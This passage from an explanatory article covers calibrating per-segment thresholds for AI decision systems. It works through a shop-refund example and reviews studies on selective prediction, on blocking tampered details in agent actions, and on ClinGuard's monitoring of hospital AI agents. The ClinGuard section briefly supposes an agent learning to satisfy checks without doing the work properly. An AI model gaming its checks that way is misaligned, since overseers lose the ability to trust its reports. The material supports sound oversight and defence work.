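| Tasks completed if the software rejects flagged actions | 35.1% | 27.4% | 9.9% |
| Tasks completed if it restores trusted values | 35.1% | 35.0% | 25.2% |
| Harmless details blocked or changed | 0% | 16.4% | 30.6% |

Part of this loss comes from the stricter limits, since 1% is much lower than 10%. The thresholds were probably also stricter than they needed to be. Aldirawi and Guo show that in a large segment with few tied scores, the average error rate should be close to the limit. Error rates of at most 0.3% under a 1% limit suggest that many scores were tied, so the threshold could only move past whole groups of details with the same score.

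Credentials were too rare to have their own threshold. Each calibration sample contained between 0 and 22, and the smallest error limit they could support averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. The researchers pooled credentials with targets and commands, which made a 1% limit possible for the pool. But if credentials were 5% of the pool, that limit would allow an error rate of 20% among them. The tests produced no errors on credentials, but included only about 91 across all six models. Showing an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300.

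A limit of this kind also depends on how common attacks are. In the test data, attackers had tried to tamper with 85% to 94% of the targets. If they tried this on only 1% of targets in real use, a system with no protection would meet a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues therefore offer a version that calibrates only on attacked cases, so the result doesn't change with how common attacks are. If the shop sets a limit on missed fraud, it should likewise count missed frauds as a share of all frauds rather than of all refunds.

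The tests replayed recorded runs, so the agents could not try another way to finish a task after the software blocked a step. The method also checks only the details of an action, so an agent that picks the wrong tool or forgets a step can still pass.

### Small groups inside larger ones

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested whether one threshold stays valid when the mix of cases changes. Three small language models answered school science questions and could decline when unsure. No more than 10% of the questions they answered were supposed to be wrong. The researchers calibrated the threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard.

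| Model | Trials over the limit with one threshold | Trials over the limit with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

Qwen3-4B's average error rate was 9.9%, so many of the failures behind the 47% figure were probably only slightly over the limit. The test also used the models' own scores to define which questions counted as hard, which could have biased it against a single threshold. When another model's scores defined difficulty instead, a single threshold still broke the limit in 31% to 39% of trials. Separate thresholds broke it in 2% of trials for the first two models and 7% for Gemma-3-4B.

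Some groents are too small to set a separate threshold from their own data, so the researchers added a hierarchy. In the shop, the hierarchy could go from laptops to electronics to all refunds. For a laptop refund, the system first tries the laptop threshold. If there are too few laptop cases to set one, or the refund doesn't clear it, the system tries the threshold for electronics and then the one for all refunds. If the refund clears none of them, a person makes the decision.

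Each broader threshold must be calibrated only on the cases that narrower thresholds did not accept. For example, the laptop threshold accepts the easiest laptop refunds before the rest reach the electronics threshold, so calibrating the electronics threshold on all electronics refunds would make the remaining ones look easier than they are.

The researchers tested the hierarchy without changing the mix of questions. It never exceeded the limit in 500 trials for Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, while a single threshold exceeded it in 11% and 9% of trials. But coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 48% for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-3-4B answered only 8% of the questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions, the hierarchy answered almost no questions. All 500 trials reshuffled the same 1,172 questions, so they are weaker evidence than 500 new tests.

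The single threshold failed in 11% of trials, although the method is supposed to fail in at most 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration sample. Another likely cause is that they tried 100 cut-offs and kept the loosest one that passed, without testing them in a fixed order as *SCOUT* does. Chance variation in the test questions may also have added some failures.

Under the hierarchy, a £4,000 refund that fails the high-risk threshold could still clear the threshold for all refunds. That broader threshold limits mistakes across all the refunds left to it, so the limit could be met despite mistakes on a few large refunds if there are many small ones. The shop should use the hierarchy only between groups where mistakes cost about the same, and send a high-risk refund to staff as soon as it fails its own threshold.

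### Segments that overlap

A refund request can be both high risk and in a language other than English. Suppose the shop calibrates each segment separately and gets a cut-off of 0.985 for high-risk requests and 0.970 for requests in other languages. It can require a request in both segments to clear both cut-offs, so 0.985 applies. Each segment's limit on wrong automated decisions still holds, because a stricter cut-off can't increase the number of those decisions.

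However, neither limit applies separately to refunds that belong to both segments. A 2% limit for the shop's 300 high-risk refunds allows six errors, and all six could fall among the 20 refunds in other languages, which would be a 30% error rate for that group. Most combinations of segments contain too few cases to set a separate threshold.

Aldirawi and Guo compare two methods for overlapping groups. Their systems give a list of possible answers instead of a single answer, so a longer list is more cautious. The first method makes a list for each group separately and combines them. The second calibrates the final list as a whole and applies the most cautious group's threshold to everyone.

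Both methods keep the average loss in every group within its limit, but each can be too cautious. A combined list may be longer than necessary because an answer added for one group also protects another. In one mathematical example, where near misses count as smaller errors, the group furthest below its limit has a loss of only 0.06 when 0.10 is permitted. The second method can remove this excess caution, but it may give easy groups long lists because one difficult group needs them. Neither method was better in every experiment. A shop whose thresholds differ widely between segments would probably do better to keep them separate.

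### Segments that the system creates

The rules so far assume that the shop knows a refund's segment before the system makes a decision. Suppose instead that the system first scores a refund from the order record and, if the score is below the cut-off, asks the customer for a photo and tries again. The cut-off then determines which refunds belong to the segment "refunds decided after a photo". Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds easier refunds to that segment, so an error rate measured there before the change describes a different group.

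Baghi shows how a cut-off can fail for a whole segment when the segment depends on which cases pass. In the example, 90% of cases pass the cut-off, and the system puts the other 10% in a special segment. Every case in that segment then fails the same cut-off, even though it would work for 90% of cases in any segment fixed beforehand.

The shop can avoid this in two ways. It can decide when to ask for a photo using a rule that doesn't depend on the calibrated cut-off, then calibrate the photo segment. Or it can write down several policies in advance, each stating when to ask for a photo and when to decide, and test every policy in every segment, correcting for the number of tests. It may then choose any policy, as long as staff decide the refunds in segments where that policy failed.

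Baghi tested the first approach on data in which a system could obtain extra information, such as a sound recording or another sensor reading. The limit was 10%.

| Dataset | Answered: one threshold | Worst segment: one threshold | Answered: separate thresholds | Worst segment: separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI | 34.2% | 14.5% | 35.0% | 3.4% |
| IEMOCAP | 18.9% | 6.4% | 20.3% | 0.4% |
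| MHEALTH | 37.4% | 12.3% | 36.2% | 0.9% |

Separate thresholds barely reduced coverage here, but each segment had its own 10% chance of a bad threshold. When Baghi required 90% confidence in all the segments together, coverage on MHEALTH, which had the least data per segment, fell to 1.4%.

An "error" in this table is a disagreement with a model that had all the information. That model was right only about half the time on CMU-MOSEI and 60% of the time on IEMOCAP. When Baghi calibrated against the true answers instead, the system didn't answer any cases in either dataset. The results for these two datasets therefore show that extra information would rarely have changed the system's answer, but not that the answer was right.

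One medical study compared a system's answers with cardiologists' diagnoses of heart attacks. The system started with one signal from a heart recording and could add more. It answered for 71.2% of 1,904 patients and disagreed with the cardiologist on 7.4% of those. But about a third of its answers for heart attack patients were wrong. The limit applied to patients grouped by how many signals the system had used, so it did not protect patients grouped by illness.

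### What breaks a guarantee

Separate thresholds protect the shop when the mix between segments changes. If high-risk refunds double from 3% to 6% of requests, the limit within each segment still holds. It may not hold if the mix within a segment changes, for example because bicycle customers start buying electric bikes. Rahman and colleagues give a standard formula for the worst case. If d is the total variation distance between the old and new cases, the limit rises from a to

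a + d

If 5% of bicycle refunds are now an entirely new kind, d can be as high as 5%, which would raise a 2% limit to 7%. The shop rarely knows d, so the formula is mainly a reason to recalibrate.

Thresholds sometimes stay valid after such changes. Rahman and colleagues kept theirs fixed while they changed the model or the type of attack in eight ways. Separate conformal thresholds met a 2% limit every time, while a single conformal threshold met it 57.5% of the time. But separate thresholds set without the conformal formula worked equally well, so the benefit came from separating the roles. Having room to spare under the limit probably helped too.

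Even a new prompt can invalidate a threshold. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, its error rate at the old threshold rose from 7.3% to 20.3%, twice the limit. A new threshold brought the error rate down to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Rewording the prompt more formally made hardly any difference. A shop can't tell in advance which prompt changes will affect the threshold, so it should test every one.

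Recalibrating a threshold brings the error rate back within its limit, but it doesn't improve a bad score. In one test by Rahman and colleagues, the score became almost useless. With an old threshold, the error rate for targets averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case. New thresholds cut the average to 0.04%, but only by blocking or changing 84% of harmless details.

Old labels may not help much after a change. Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from one set of questions to another. With 500 labelled questions from the new set, it could answer 70% of them within the limit. Adding the old labelled questions reduced this to 42%. With only 25 new labelled questions and no old ones, it couldn't answer any within the limit.

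Related cases, such as several targets in one agent's run or several refunds for one customer, also weaken a guarantee. Rahman and colleagues suggest keeping one detail per run, or treating a whole run as wrong if the system lets through any bad detail. Tommasino and Rinaldi take the second approach with related slides. The shop could count customers instead of refunds, but its limit would then apply to the share of customers who suffer a mistake.

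Repeated testing can lead the shop to accept a bad threshold, just as testing many segments can. A segment exactly at the limit has a 46% chance of passing at least one of 12 monthly tests, so the shop should decide in advance how many attempts it will allow and correct for that number.

### A maintenance routine

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes hospital software that checks what an AI agent proposes to do, such as sending a patient's documents to a nursing home. The software can approve the action, return it for changes, block it or pass it to a person. Each type of task has its own thresholds, which also depend on the risk and the hospital unit. A confidence of 0.9 is only the starting value.

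New thresholds first run in shadow mode, in which the system proposes actions but doesn't carry them out. At the shop, staff would decide every refund in a segment while the system records what it would have done. The shop would then have labels for refunds on both sides of the cut-off, and a bad threshold wouldn't harm any customers.

In ClinGuard, a threshold may need adjusting if staff override the system too often. The new value goes back to shadow mode, and clinicians must review the results before it goes live. As in the shop's audits, reviewers should judge the cases without seeing the system's answer. Wu and colleagues also test proposed changes on stored cases, checking which actions each change would newly allow and which it would newly block.

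After launch, ClinGuard compares results with the shadow period using a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. This detects a small but lasting change that no single week would reveal. Suppose the shop audits 100 automated medium-risk refunds a week and normally finds one mistake. It could keep a running total:

new total = old total + mistakes this week − 1.5

The 1.5 is the usual one mistake plus 0.5 to allow for chance. The total never goes below zero, and the shop investigates when it reaches 4.

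| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |

The shop never finds more than three mistakes in a week, but it gets an alarm in week 7. A lower alarm level would detect problems sooner but cause more false alarms. Each segment needs its own total, because a combined total will hide a problem in a small segment.

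ClinGuard sets a new baseline whenever the model, the rules or the steps of a task change. If results get worse, it automatically gives the agent less freedom and sends the remaining work to people. It also raises an alarm if approvals reach 100% without a recent change in the rules, because the agent may have learned to satisfy the checks without doing the work properly.

The shop could use these triggers:

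| What happens | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| The model, prompt or refund policy changes | Returns every affected segment to shadow mode and recalibrates it |
| A segment starts to include new products or customers | Audits the new cases separately and recalibrates if they differ |
| The running total reaches the alarm level | Sends the whole segment to staff until it finds the cause |
| Coverage or the spread of scores changes suddenly | Audits a random sample, even if nobody has reported a mistake |
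| The cost of a mistake or a review changes | Recalculates the threshold from the cost rule |

The evidence for ClinGuard comes only from bench tests and old patient records. Wu and colleagues inserted faults into proposed actions, such as a missing document or an invented policy number. The software caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in artificial records and 87.4% of 500 in records from real patients. They designed the faults around the software's own checks, so naturally occurring errors may be harder to catch. The software approved no actions in these tests, partly because the records lacked required documents, so the tests can't show whether it would approve good actions.

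Nobody has yet tested whether the routine keeps thresholds valid over time. Wu and colleagues plan a trial at Duke University's hospitals, in which units will switch to the system in random order after a period in shadow mode. The main measures will be how quickly patients get a nursing home place and how often staff have to redo work, with near misses as a secondary measure.
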